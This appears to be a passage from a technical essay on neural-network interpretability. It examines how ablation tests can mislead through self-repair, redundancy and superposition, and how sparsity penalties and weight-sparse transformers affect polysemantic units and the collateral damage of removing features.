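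Erasure is also routine in many models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in unablated language models from seven families. In five families, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2 on average. If the two outputs are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one wrote. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove the correction it would have triggered, which looks like repair even if there is no backup.

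There are clearer cases of one head taking over another's function. When GPT-2 small does the two-name task that Li and Janson used, certain heads copy the right name into the answer. If a researcher ablates them, heads in later layers start copying it. Rushing and Nanda report that, on more varied text, these later heads sometimes copy names even when the main heads are intact. They suggest that the first capable head to detect that a name is needed copies it and writes a signal that it has done so, and that a later head copies the name if that signal is missing. In support of this, the later heads began copying names when the researchers fed them the residual stream that the main heads normally receive. If this is right, deleting the backup heads along with the main ones will also harm the model's performance on text where the backups normally do the copying.

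Not everything has a backup, however. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, don't seem to be self-repaired.

### "Removing the unit did nothing, so the unit does not matter"

This inference is valid only under several conditions, and redundancy is just one of the things that can break them.

The test must be able to detect a decline, which a thresholded measure or an average over too many inputs may hide. Rushing and Nanda concentrate on the 2 percent of tokens where a head's direct effect is highest, because most components matter on only a few tokens. If deleting a unit adds 0.5 to the loss on 2 percent of tokens and nothing elsewhere, the average loss rises by only 0.01.

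The ablation also has to remove everything the unit contributed, which mean ablation does not do, and avoid spoofing. Zero ablation can shrink S so much that the correct token's logit rises, even though the head was helping to predict that token.

Silencing a unit removes a feature only if no other unit can supply it. A small experiment in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) shows that this condition can fail badly. Oskin replaced part of each feed-forward layer in a 125-million-parameter language model with units that compute a graded version of "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separates function words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas, from content words. Silencing its output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. (A nat is a unit of prediction loss, and each extra nat lowers the probability of the correct token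 by a factor of about 2.7.) Oskin then erased the feature's direction from the layer's whole output, which removes the feature from all the units that carry it at once. This increased the loss 148 times as much as erasing a random direction. For a second feature, which marks sentence boundaries, the increase was 228 times as large.

Oskin concludes that a test of importance in a redundant network should ablate directions rather than units. The ratios support the claim that the model uses these features, but they don't show how much it depends on them. A random direction in a layer of 768 dimensions contains on average only 1/768 of the squared length of the output, so erasing one may barely raise the loss. If it raises the loss by 0.00001 nats, an increase 148 times as large is still only about 0.0015 nats. A feature's direction may also overlap with other features. Erasing the function-word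 direction hurt predictions at function words only 1.6 times as much as elsewhere, so much of the damage may be unrelated to function words.

Finally, "matter" has to mean "is needed while every other unit stays in place". This definition suits an engineer who wants to prune one unit to save computation, but not one who wants to prune several. Nor does it suit anyone who wants to remove a feature, because they must remove every copy, including those that make no difference individually. Whether it suits someone trying to explain the network is open to dispute. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an answer lies with the layer that produces it in the intact network or with the components that compensate after an ablation.

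### Comparing single with joint removal

A better test is to delete units A and B separately and then together, and divide the loss from deleting both by the sum of the two separate losses. A ratio of 1 means the losses add up. The test is more informative alongside its opposite, which is to run the network on an input without the feature and set one unit to the activity it has when the feature is present. The table gives the results for two units. The backup, B, compensates for 70 percent of the loss of A.

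| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Ratio | Ability from restoring A | Ability from restoring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 0 | 0 | 1 | unbounded | 1 | 1 |
| Shares | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| A with backup B | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 3.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reader needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Chain, A feeds B | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 |

A larger loss from removing two units together than the sum of their individual losses suggests that they are copies or backups. A smaller loss suggests that a downstream component needs both units or that one unit feeds the other. Restoring a unit's normal activity distinguishes copies from backups, because a backup is normally silent and restoring it has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes copies, shares and joint requirements as OR, ADDER and AND gates respectively. It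 proves that corrupting components of a normal run can't find every input of an OR gate, but restoring components can. The reverse is true for AND gates.

The most direct measurements of this ratio come from Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied eight triples of sparse-autoencoder latents with related biological functions, with one latent each from layers 0, 5 and 11. Kendiukhov silenced the latents singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells, and measured the effect on latents in layer 17. For triples from the same biological pathway, the joint effect averaged 0.59 times the sum of the single effects. A companion study of 20 pairs had found a ratio of 0.74. The ratio for a single latent is 1.0 by definition.

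The falling ratio fits a chain better than a set of copies, though Kendiukhov interprets it as redundancy that deepens as more features are deleted. If the three single effects are equal and each is set to 1, ratios of 0.74 for two deletions and 0.59 for three mean that the second deletion adds 0.48 and the third adds 0.29. Later deletions in a chain would add less because they have little left to interrupt, and latents from three successive depths could well form a chain. If the latents were copies, the early deletions would have little effect and the last a large one, so the ratio would rise above 1. The only triple that mixed two pathways had a ratio of 0.56, no higher than the others, which counts somewhat against the idea that the latents hold copies of the same pathway's information.

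Kendiukhov also found joint effects above the sum in only 7 of 5,000 cases, and concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once. But deleting the inputs of such a gate gives a ratio below 1, so this result can't rule out such gates. The measure may also lower the ratio. It adds up absolute effects, so two latents that push a later one in opposite directions have a small joint effect and a large sum. In the network with weights of 5.5 and −4.5, the ratio would be 0.1. A latent that has already fallen to zero also can't fall further when more of its inputs are deleted.

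In Oskin's model, by contrast, the ratio is above 1. Deleting the fuzzy-logic units from all twelve layers raised the loss by 5.16 nats, about 1.5 times the total of roughly 3.5 nats from deleting them one layer at a time. The first layer alone accounted for 2.23 nats of that total. Copies or backups spread over the layers would explain the excess, but so would compounding damage, in which each deletion pushes later layers further from their normal input. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, which suggests that compounding is a serious possibility. Isolating redundancy would require comparing the ratio for the suspected carriers with the ratio for random sets of the same size.

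The ratio helps to separate backups from the false repair that normalisation produces. If two heads like the one in the example above each have a direct effect of 0.5, and each deletion raises S/S′ by 0.02, the logit falls by 0.21 when either head is deleted and by 0.44 when both are. The ratio is then 0.44/0.42, or about 1.05, whereas a backup gives 3.3. Two components whose output is partly erased by a later one also give a ratio of 1 if the erasure is proportional. But two weak shares would also produce small single losses and a ratio near 1, so the losses should be compared with the direct effects. Rushing and Nanda advise avoiding zero ablation or holding S fixed while ablating.

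No one can run the test on every combination of units. A feed-forward layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, which form about 60.6 million pairs. Casper and colleagues note that finding the largest set of units a network can lose is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. The experimenter therefore has to guess which units belong together, and a wrong guess can hide the redundancy. If A and B are copies and a third copy, C, is not in the test, deleting A and B together has no more effect than deleting either alone. Erasing a direction avoids the guess within one layer, but backups in later layers can still restore the feature.

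## One unit with many features: three causes and their damage

Features can share a unit for three reasons, which affect how much deleting the unit harms each feature and whether another method could avoid that harm. The features' directions may be at right angles to each other but rotated relative to the unit axes. There may be more features than dimensions, so some have to overlap. Or two features may have ended up on the same unit by accident, although the layer had room to keep them apart.

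### What a deletion leaves behind

Suppose a later component reads feature A by taking the dot product of the layer's state with A's direction. In the mixed code, where A is (½, ½, ½, ½) and B is (½, −½, ½, −½), this reading equals a, the strength of A. Deleting unit 1 removes the term ½ × ½(a + b) from the dot product, so the reading becomes ¾a − ¼b. It keeps three quarters of A's strength, and a quarter of B's leaks in with a negative sign, which engineers call *crosstalk*. The same calculation for B gives ¾b − ¼a.

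Choosing different units to delete doesn't help, because every entry in the mixed code is ½ or −½. Deleting any k units leaves both features at 1 − k/4 of their strength. A disappears completely only when all four units are deleted, which also removes B, whereas erasing A's direction would leave B untouched. The choice of units does affect the crosstalk. Deleting units 1 and 2 leaves ½a and ½b, because the two leaks cancel, but deleting units 1 and 3 leaves ½(a − b) and ½(b − a), which are the same signal with opposite signs.

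Rotation causes this damage, and some of it is reversible. Without unit 1, units 3 and 4 still add up to *a*, so a little further training of the later component could restore both features, including the one the engineer wanted to remove.

The shared code has A at (1, 0, 0, 0) and B at (−1, 0, 0, 0). Deleting unit 1 destroys both features, because the other three units carry no information about them. Erasing A's direction also erases B, which lies on the same line. The overlap is accidental, since the layer has four units for only two features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks where every feature could have had its own dimension. Random starting weights can put several features on one neuron, and a sparsity penalty or noise can keep them there.

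Superposition, in the strict sense of more features than dimensions, leaves no such room. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in two units, with directions (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If each reading passes through a ReLU, all three features are recovered exactly as long as only one is present at a time. Deleting unit 1 removes the first feature and reduces the readings of the other two to ¾. Deleting unit 2 leaves the first feature intact but makes the other two indistinguishable, because either one now produces a reading of ¼ for both. Since the first feature lies along unit 1, deleting that unit erases exactly that feature's direction, so even a precisely aimed removal weakens the other features.

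| Cause | Example | Would other units spare B? | Would erasing A's direction spare B? | Is there room to separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Mixed code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Superposition | Three features in two units | Not fully | In part | Not while all the features stay |
| Accident | Shared code | No | No | Yes |

The causes can occur together. A layer with more features than dimensions may also have its directions rotated against the neurons.

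### Which features get a dimension to themselves

The three features in the plane each have a capacity of ⅔, or two thirds of a dimension to themselves. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions, so a larger share for one feature leaves less for the rest. Scherlis and colleagues worked out the best division for a small network in which the mathematics is tractable. Its task is to compute v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where the xᵢ are independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs. The expected squared error is

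(k − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, nᵢ is its squared length, and k is the average fourth power of a feature. The first sum is the penalty for representing features at the wrong strength, including leaving them out. The second is the penalty for overlap. Rare features have a high k, which raises the penalty for omission relative to the penalty for overlap. For instance, if a feature is present with probability p and uniformly distributed around zero when present, k is 9/(5p).

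The error is lowest when a little more capacity would help every sharing feature equally. If λ is the importance at which a feature earns a whole dimension, the best capacity is

Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) × vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. Features with an importance above λ get a dimension each, those below 2λ/(k − 1) get nothing, and those in between share. If k is 3 or less, no sharing occurs, and the network represents only as many features as it has dimensions. In the uniform case, k falls to 3 when a feature is present in 60 percent of inputs.

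Suppose a network has six features and three neurons, and each feature is present in one input out of twenty, so k is 36. If all six features are equally important, each gets half a dimension. If one is more than about 2.3 times as important as each of the others, it gets a full dimension. If it is less than about 0.09 times as important as each of the others, the network does not represent it.

This suggests which features will cause collateral damage when removed. A common and important feature probably has its own dimension, so erasing its direction should do little harm to other features, although deleting neurons may still harm them if that dimension is not aligned with a single neuron. The features people want to remove, such as knowledge of a particular toxin, are usually rare. They are useful enough for the network to have learned them but have little effect on its average error,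 so they probably fall in the middle band and share dimensions with other features. Those other features would also be rare and moderately useful, and a retain set of general text covers such features poorly.

How many other features a removal can damage depends on how the feature directions group together. Scherlis and colleagues prove that, when a layer uses all its capacity, its features fall into blocks, with every direction in one block at right angles to every direction in the others. Erasing a direction can therefore damage only features in the same block. If the neurons line up with small blocks, deleting a neuron also affects just a few features. The quadratic network that Scherlis and colleagues studied always formed one large block, but the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained often formed small ones, such as pairs of opposite directions.

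The thresholds shouldn't be applied to language models. In the toy model from Elhage and colleagues, with six features in three dimensions, some features remained in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than any other. The derivation also assumes that features occur independently, which is doubtful for knowledge of toxins and knowledge of ordinary chemistry.

### Entangled neurons under weight sparsity

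Evidence from trained language models is less direct. In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that have to separate similar inputs, which they called *entangled*. They reasoned that as a layer represents more features, the feature directions become more alike, and some neurons must still tell them apart. To find these neurons, they recorded each neuron's output before the activation function on ordinary text, rescaled it to mean 0 and variance 1, and measured the Wasserstein distance between its distribution and a bell curve. This is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. In Llama-2-7B, one randomly chosen neuron scored 0.050 and an entangled one 0.524.

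Sawmya and colleagues then took the highest-scoring 3 percent of neurons in every feed-forward layer of Llama-3-8B and removed most of their incoming weights with SparseGPT, a pruning algorithm that adjusts the surviving weights to compensate. Pruning these neurons did far more harm than pruning a random 3 percent, and more harm than pruning the neurons with the largest weights or the highest average output. The model lost much of its ability in mathematics and general reasoning. It collapsed once 95 percent of the weights into these neurons were gone, but removing as many from random neurons did not make it collapse.

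A second experiment offers some support for the idea that this happens because the neurons serve several functions. Sawmya and colleagues sorted the inputs to each layer into 16 clusters and pruned a separate copy of the weights for each cluster, so each copy handled only a narrow range of inputs. Performance recovered much more for the entangled neurons than for random ones. Within clusters, the Wasserstein distance fell for 98 percent of the entangled neurons, by a median of 42 percent. However, a more direct measure of how far a neuron separates similar inputs fell by a median of only 9 percent.

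Wasserstein distance from a bell curve is a poor measure of polysemanticity. A neuron that detects one feature perfectly, and is on for half the inputs and off for the rest, always outputs 1 or −1 after rescaling. Its distance is about 0.54, slightly higher than that of the entangled example from Llama-2-7B, even though it responds to only one feature.

Later work suggests that many of these neurons do have a main function. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) took the top 1 percent in each layer of three language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and set any negative inputs to their activation functions to zero. The models became much worse at rating grammatical sentences above ungrammatical ones. In Llama, the extra prediction errors were mostly on punctuation and words such as determiners and auxiliaries, with few on nouns and verbs. These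 neurons may be fragile because they make the fine distinctions that grammar needs, rather than because they mix unrelated features.

Either way, average activity is an incomplete guide to a neuron's role, so pruning scores based on it call for caution. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, changed SparseGPT to preserve the differences between a layer's outputs for pairs of inputs, with only a small weight on the outputs themselves. On Llama 2 models, this gave better predictions at every level of pruning they tried, from 50 to 75 percent of weights removed, with the largest gains at the highest levels.

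### Measuring collateral damage

None of these methods reveals directly what a deletion will cost. The engineer has to measure it:

collateral ratio = (loss on unrelated features per deleted unit) ÷ (the same loss per randomly deleted unit)

The engineer lists the features to keep before choosing any units, deletes the chosen units together, and measures the loss on the listed features. For comparison, the engineer deletes the same number of random units from the same layers, using the same replacement value, and averages the loss over several draws. Random deletion also causes spoofing and some damage, so the engineer divides the loss from the chosen units by this average. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the chosen units carry more of the retained features than typical units do.

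A ratio of 1 doesn't mean that the units are monosemantic. Removing any one unit from the mixed code removes a quarter of B's strength, so the ratio is 1 whichever unit the engineer chooses. The absolute loss has to appear next to the ratio. A low loss can also mislead if a retained feature has a backup.

The grammar experiment shows why a second comparison is useful. Changing the top 1 percent of entangled neurons in Llama raised the error rate on eight tests of other abilities, such as science questions and common-sense reasoning, by about 4 percentage points on average. Changing a random 1 percent had no appreciable effect, so the ratio is very high. But Kong and colleagues also changed the 40 percent of neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances, a share they chose because changing it harmed the model's general text prediction as much as changing the top 1 percent did. That raised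 the error rate on the other abilities by about 11 points and left grammar largely intact.

So removing each entangled neuron did roughly 15 times as much damage to unrelated abilities as removing each low-scoring one, but when the two groups were matched for overall harm, removing the entangled group did less than half as much unrelated damage. The figure per neuron matters for pruning a model to save computation. For removing a feature, the ratio of unrelated loss to target loss also matters, because a unit whose deletion causes a lot of both may still be the best one to delete. The matched comparison is an imperfect guide to that ratio because overall harm includes harm to the target.

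### When the observer's concepts are wrong

Since the verdict depends on the list of features, a sceptic may object that calling a unit polysemantic describes the observer more than the network. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature, and the verdict on a neuron that responds to "cat" and "car" can depend on which one is used. If a feature is any function of the input, "cat or car" is a single feature and the neuron is monosemantic. If a feature is a property that people understand, a neuron may look mixed because it responds to a real property that nobody has named. They preferred to define a feature as a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. On that definition, calling a neuron polysemantic is a prediction about a larger network, which is difficult to check.

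Word senses support the objection. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, asked whether a neuron that responds to both riverbanks and financial banks mixes two concepts or merely detects the word "bank". They took 407 words with several meanings and compared feed-forward activations for pairs of sentences, separately varying whether each pair shared a target word and whether it shared a meaning. In all nine language models they tested, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. In Llama-2-70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. The word's influence declined in later layers but didn't disappear.

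How much apparent polysemanticity this explains depends on whether we count input pairs or neurons. Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57 percent of the pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word form. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the standard score, they reclassified only 6.5 percent of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2, and 10.4 percent on average across layers. They consider this a lower bound because the correction covered only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word.

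They also found that 18 to 36 percent of the sparse-autoencoder latents active on these words were *sense-blind*, meaning they responded about equally to both meanings of a word. Autoencoders with four times as many latents had similar rates. One sense-blind latent responded equally to both senses of 232 words, among them "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on almost half of all inputs. It responds to too many words to identify any one of them, so not all sense-blind latents are word detectors, although Ait Hou and Hwa say that this one encodes word form.

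For removal, the reply to the sceptic is that the collateral ratio requires a list of abilities to keep, but doesn't require anyone to name what a unit represents. If the engineer wants to remove one meaning of "bank" and keep the other, a neuron that serves both is a bad choice for deletion, whether it carries two features or one. The engineer can still be wrong about what belongs on the list, but that is a mistake about the purpose of the removal.

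Editing experiments support this, though the effect is small. ROME changes what a language model predicts about a subject by rewriting feed-forward weights. Ait Hou and Hwa used it to change a prediction for one sense of a word, then scored how well the edit preserved predictions for the other sense. Edits restricted to neurons that distinguish the senses scored 0.540, edits to all neurons scored 0.519, and edits restricted to neurons that don't distinguish them scored 0.512. The difference between the first two is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but it would be of little help in practice.

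Their deletion results are noisier. Silencing 142 GPT-2 neurons selective for one sense raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.55 on sentences with that sense. Silencing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.64, so the 0.55 rise is within the range of chance variation. The effect was much clearer for the other sense, where perplexity rose by 2.62 on the target sentences and 0.10 on the rest. Silencing sense-blind neurons had little effect for either sense, perhaps because many other neurons also encode the word's identity.

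If two features are truly related, the ratio will still be high, and correctly so, because the deletion harms an ability the engineer wanted to keep, but the remedy is different. Suppose Python and Java both depend on one feature for loops. Moving features to separate units won't let the engineer remove that feature from Python alone, because Java depends on it too. The engineer has to accept the loss or choose a narrower target, such as Python's own syntax. To find out which case applies, the engineer can look for units that affect one ability but not the other. Such units show that the two abilities are at least partly separable, as some word senses seem to be. Failing to find any is weaker evidence that the abilities are inseparable, since rotation alone can make two separate features impossible to tell apart by deleting whole units.

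## Why sparsity penalties concentrate features but can leave units mixed

A sparsity penalty, such as an L1 penalty on activations during training, tends to undo rotation by aligning features with the unit axes, so that few units carry each feature. The common claim that sparsity reduces polysemanticity is then right. But the penalty acts on the number of units that carry each feature, and it can leave two unrelated features on one unit even when other units are idle.

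### What each code costs

Suppose feature A is present at strength 1 and B is absent. The activations are the entries of A's direction, and the penalty is λ times the sum of their absolute values. That sum is ½ + ½ + ½ + ½ = 2 in the mixed code, 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 in the copied code, and 1 in both the one-to-one code and the shared code. In each code, the penalty is the same if B is present at strength 1 and A is absent.

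A direction of length 1 that runs evenly across k units has entries of size 1/√k, so its L1 penalty is √k. Spreading a feature evenly over all 512 neurons of a layer therefore gives a penalty about 22.6 times as large as keeping it on one. A penalty on squared activations would not concentrate the feature, because the squares add up to 1 however the feature is spread.

These figures assume that directions keep their length. Otherwise the network could halve every activation and double the weights that read them, which would halve the penalty without moving any feature to a different unit. A training setup has to prevent this, for example by using the same weights to write and read each feature.

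The penalty does not favor the one-to-one code over the shared code. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the penalty is even lower for the shared code, because the features cancel out, while the one-to-one code has a penalty of 2. Only the task loss discourages sharing, and it does so only on inputs where the features occur together.

The codes rank differently under penalties on other quantities. The table gives the penalty per feature, assuming a unit's weights are the entries of A and B on its axis. The overlap penalty is the squared dot product of the two directions.

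| Code | L1 on activations | L1 on weights | Group penalty on units | Overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copied | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Mixed | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Shared | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |

The two L1 penalties give the same figures here, but they affect rare features differently. An activation penalty adds to the loss only when a feature is present, whereas a weight penalty adds to it on every input. A feature that occurs in one input out of a thousand contributes little to the task loss, so a weight penalty is more likely than an activation penalty to eliminate it.

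The group penalty is lowest for the shared code. Unit 1 has the weights 1 and −1, whose combined length is 1.41, while two separate units would have a total length of 2. This makes the group penalty useful for narrowing a network, but on its own it favours polysemantic units. Only the overlap penalty penalizes sharing, and it has no effect on spreading. Adding it to an L1 penalty would give the one-to-one code the lowest total penalty of the four.

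### How two features end up on one unit

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call accidental sharing *incidental polysemanticity*. An earlier write-up, *Incidental polysemanticity*, derives it for a small network that encodes n features in m ≥ n neurons and then reconstructs them. The network uses the same weights to encode and decode each feature and applies a ReLU to its outputs. Each training input has exactly one active feature, with value 1.

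When feature i is present, the layer's state is its direction dᵢ, and the output for feature j is ReLU(dᵢ·dⱼ). The loss is therefore

L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖dᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(dᵢ·dⱼ)² + λ‖dᵢ‖₁]

where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of dᵢ and ‖dᵢ‖₁ is the sum of its absolute entries. The first term is the error in reconstructing feature i, the second is its crosstalk with other features, and the third is the activation penalty. Training moves each direction downhill on this loss. After absorbing constant factors into λ and the unit of time, the movement is

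change in dᵢ = (1 − ‖dᵢ‖²)dᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(dᵢ·dⱼ)dⱼ − λ sign(dᵢ)

The reconstruction term lengthens the direction, the crosstalk term pushes it away from similar directions, and the sparsity penalty pushes every nonzero entry towards zero with equal strength.

Crosstalk is weak at first, so consider the other two terms. An entry of size w grows at the rate (1 − ‖d‖²)w and shrinks at the rate λ. It therefore grows if w is above the threshold

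θ = λ/(1 − ‖d‖²)

and shrinks if w is below it. The push upwards is proportional to an entry's size, but the push downwards is the same for all, so large entries grow at the expense of small ones.

The length of the direction soon settles near the point where growth and penalty balance. The threshold is then about ‖d‖²/‖d‖₁, which is a weighted average of the entries' sizes and so lies between the smallest and the largest. For a nearly copied code with entries 0.71 and 0.70, it is about 0.705. The first entry grows, the second shrinks, and the gap widens until one is left. (Two exactly equal entries would balance, but the slightest disturbance would upset them.)

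The number of carriers falls roughly as 1/(λt)², where t is training time, and reaches one when t is on the order of 1/λ. Ignoring constant factors, a feature in a network with 100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001 has about 100 carriers at t = 10,000 and one at t = 100,000.

Crosstalk matters again when two features share a neuron. If their entries have the same sign, the dot product is positive, and each feature shrinks the other's entry until at least one entry reaches zero. If the signs are opposite, the dot product is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. This leaves no error to correct, so both features stay on the neuron and form the shared code.

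### How many neurons stay mixed

The random starting weights largely determine which neuron a feature ends up on. Two given features have their largest entry on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and the signs are opposite half the time. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

n²/2 × 1/(2m) = n²/4m

For n = 256 features, the estimate n²/(4m) gives 64 polysemantic neurons if there are m = 256 neurons and 4 if there are 4,096. Experiments with the same 256 features over this range of neuron counts confirmed the n²/m trend, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate.

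The pair count leaves out features that are displaced from a neuron by another feature and end up elsewhere. Such displacement would be common at 256 neurons, but a count that allows for it gives nearly the same answer. Each neuron has two places, one positive and one negative. If n features are placed at random in the 2m places, each place is full with probability n/2m, and both places on a neuron are full with probability about (n/2m)². Multiplying by m neurons gives n²/4m again.

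For removal, the fraction of features that share a neuron matters more than the fraction of neurons that are mixed. At 256 neurons, a quarter of the neurons are mixed, but they carry half of the features, so deleting the only neuron that carries a randomly chosen feature would also destroy an unrelated feature half the time. At 4,096 neurons, this would happen about 3 percent of the time.

Widening the layer until only one mixed neuron is expected takes n²/4 neurons for n features, or about 4.2 million for 4,096 features. Removing the need for superposition takes far fewer, since 4,096 dimensions are enough to give each of those features its own orthogonal direction. Accidental sharing depends on how training starts and proceeds, so changing the training may be more efficient than widening the layer. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating a mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights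 of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training further, in the hope that each copy keeps one of the features. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that more neurons became monosemantic when they started with a negative bias, which keeps them inactive unless their input is strong enough.

### Features that never meet

The most serious objection to this model is that no training input contains two features. A reader discussing *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that accidental sharing would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if features sometimes occurred together. An author replied that most pairs of unrelated features occur together only very rarely, but agreed that someone should test how much co-occurrence matters.

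A sparsity penalty can keep two features on the same unit even when another unit is empty. Suppose features A and B share unit 1 with opposite signs, and each is present independently with probability p. Now suppose B starts to move to an empty unit 2, keeping its length at 1. When its entry for unit 2 is e, the average squared error has fallen by 2p²e², because sharing adds error only when both features are present. But the average penalty has risen by about λpe, because B now uses two units whenever it is present. If e is small enough, the penalty rises more than the error falls, so the penalty pushes B back to unit 1.

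If λ is 0.01 and each feature is present in one input in 20, the total loss falls below its starting value once e passes about 0.1. Random variation in training might move B that far. If each feature is present in one input in 200, e has to reach about 0.6. So the reader is probably right about common features, and the author is probably right about rare ones. The features people want to remove are usually rare, so an activation penalty may leave them mixed in the same units.

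Without a sparsity penalty, this network has no privileged basis, and every neuron would respond a little to every feature. In that sense, the penalty greatly reduces polysemanticity, because it replaces mixing by rotation, which affects every neuron, with accidental sharing, which affects at most a quarter of them in this model. However, removing directions instead of neurons can separate only the features mixed by rotation.

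Frequent co-occurrence can also make latents polysemantic, as *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) finds for sparse autoencoders. If features A and B are both present at strength 1, representing them with separate latents adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while using one latent that points along their sum adds only 1.41. This can happen even if the features are uncorrelated, because it depends on how often they occur together. For example, two independent features that are each present in 90 percent of inputs occur together in 81 percent. If an autoencoder has such a joint latent as well as separate latents for A and B, the penalty has also given each feature a second latent that represents it.

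Shi and colleagues conclude that Lecomte's group showed accidental sharing in simplified settings and observed it in trained models. It is unknown how much of the polysemanticity in large networks comes from accidental sharing. Language models rarely use L1 penalties on activations, but Lecomte and colleagues also found accidental sharing with noise.

### Evidence from trained language models

The most recent evidence comes from *weight-sparse transformers*, language models trained to have mostly zero weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many of the remaining weights have a function that a short rule can describe. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model write rules for what those places had in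 common. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovered at most 25 percent. The rule also had to apply to at most half of the text.

They then tested the best rule for each weight on ten new samples of text. The rule held for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in a sparse model trained on Python code, and for 0.4 percent in Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. In a fairer comparison, between two models with the same architecture trained on the same children's stories, the figures were 9.6 percent for the sparse model and 1.5 percent for the dense one.

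This supports the claim that sparsity makes connections more specific, but it is weaker evidence about whether units are monosemantic. Most weights failed even in the sparse models, though some may have failed because their effects were too small to measure or because the rule writer missed the pattern. A weight that passed could still have two functions, since a rule in code can join unrelated conditions with "or". And a unit has many weights, so it can mix features even if each of its connections serves only one. Dense models had very few weights that had a large effect on their own, which fits the idea that they spread each function over many connections.

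The Python model and its training method come from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They used a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights instead of a penalty. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, tightening the limit until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. A penalty-based method gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

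To measure how concentrated a skill was, the researchers took 20 simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, and searched for the smallest *circuit* for each. A circuit is a set of units and connections that can do the task while all other units are held at their average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Silencing a circuit's units while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on the task. The remaining units could not adequately replace them, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a skill by deleting units.

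The units were less cleanly separated than the small circuits suggest. In the circuit for closing strings, one unit is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. The shared code has the same layout, and deleting the unit would remove both features. Few people would call this unit polysemantic, because the two features are values of one property and never occur at the same position. But the circuit's four main components had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task used only nine. Some units responded to a single feature across all the training text, and others did not. Gao and colleagues report that in complex tasks, concepts were often still "smeared across a number of nodes which also perform other tasks", though much less than in dense models.

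Some redundancy also remained. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, two attention layers wrote almost the same signal to one channel of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues wanted to simplify their description by deleting the later layer's signal and strengthening the earlier one. This would be misleading if the later layer was using the channel for a different feature. To check, they replaced the later layer's output with a linear function of the earlier layer's output. This increased the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for setting the output to zero, so most of the later signal was redundant.

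These results are partly due to width. In the identity n·r = m·s, the number of features per unit, s, falls if each feature has fewer carriers, r, or if there are more units, m. Gao and colleagues found that widening a model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved its predictions and made its circuits more compact. They suggest that still wider models might remove the remaining mixing, though it's also possible that a little superposition is useful to the network. Their sparse models already needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

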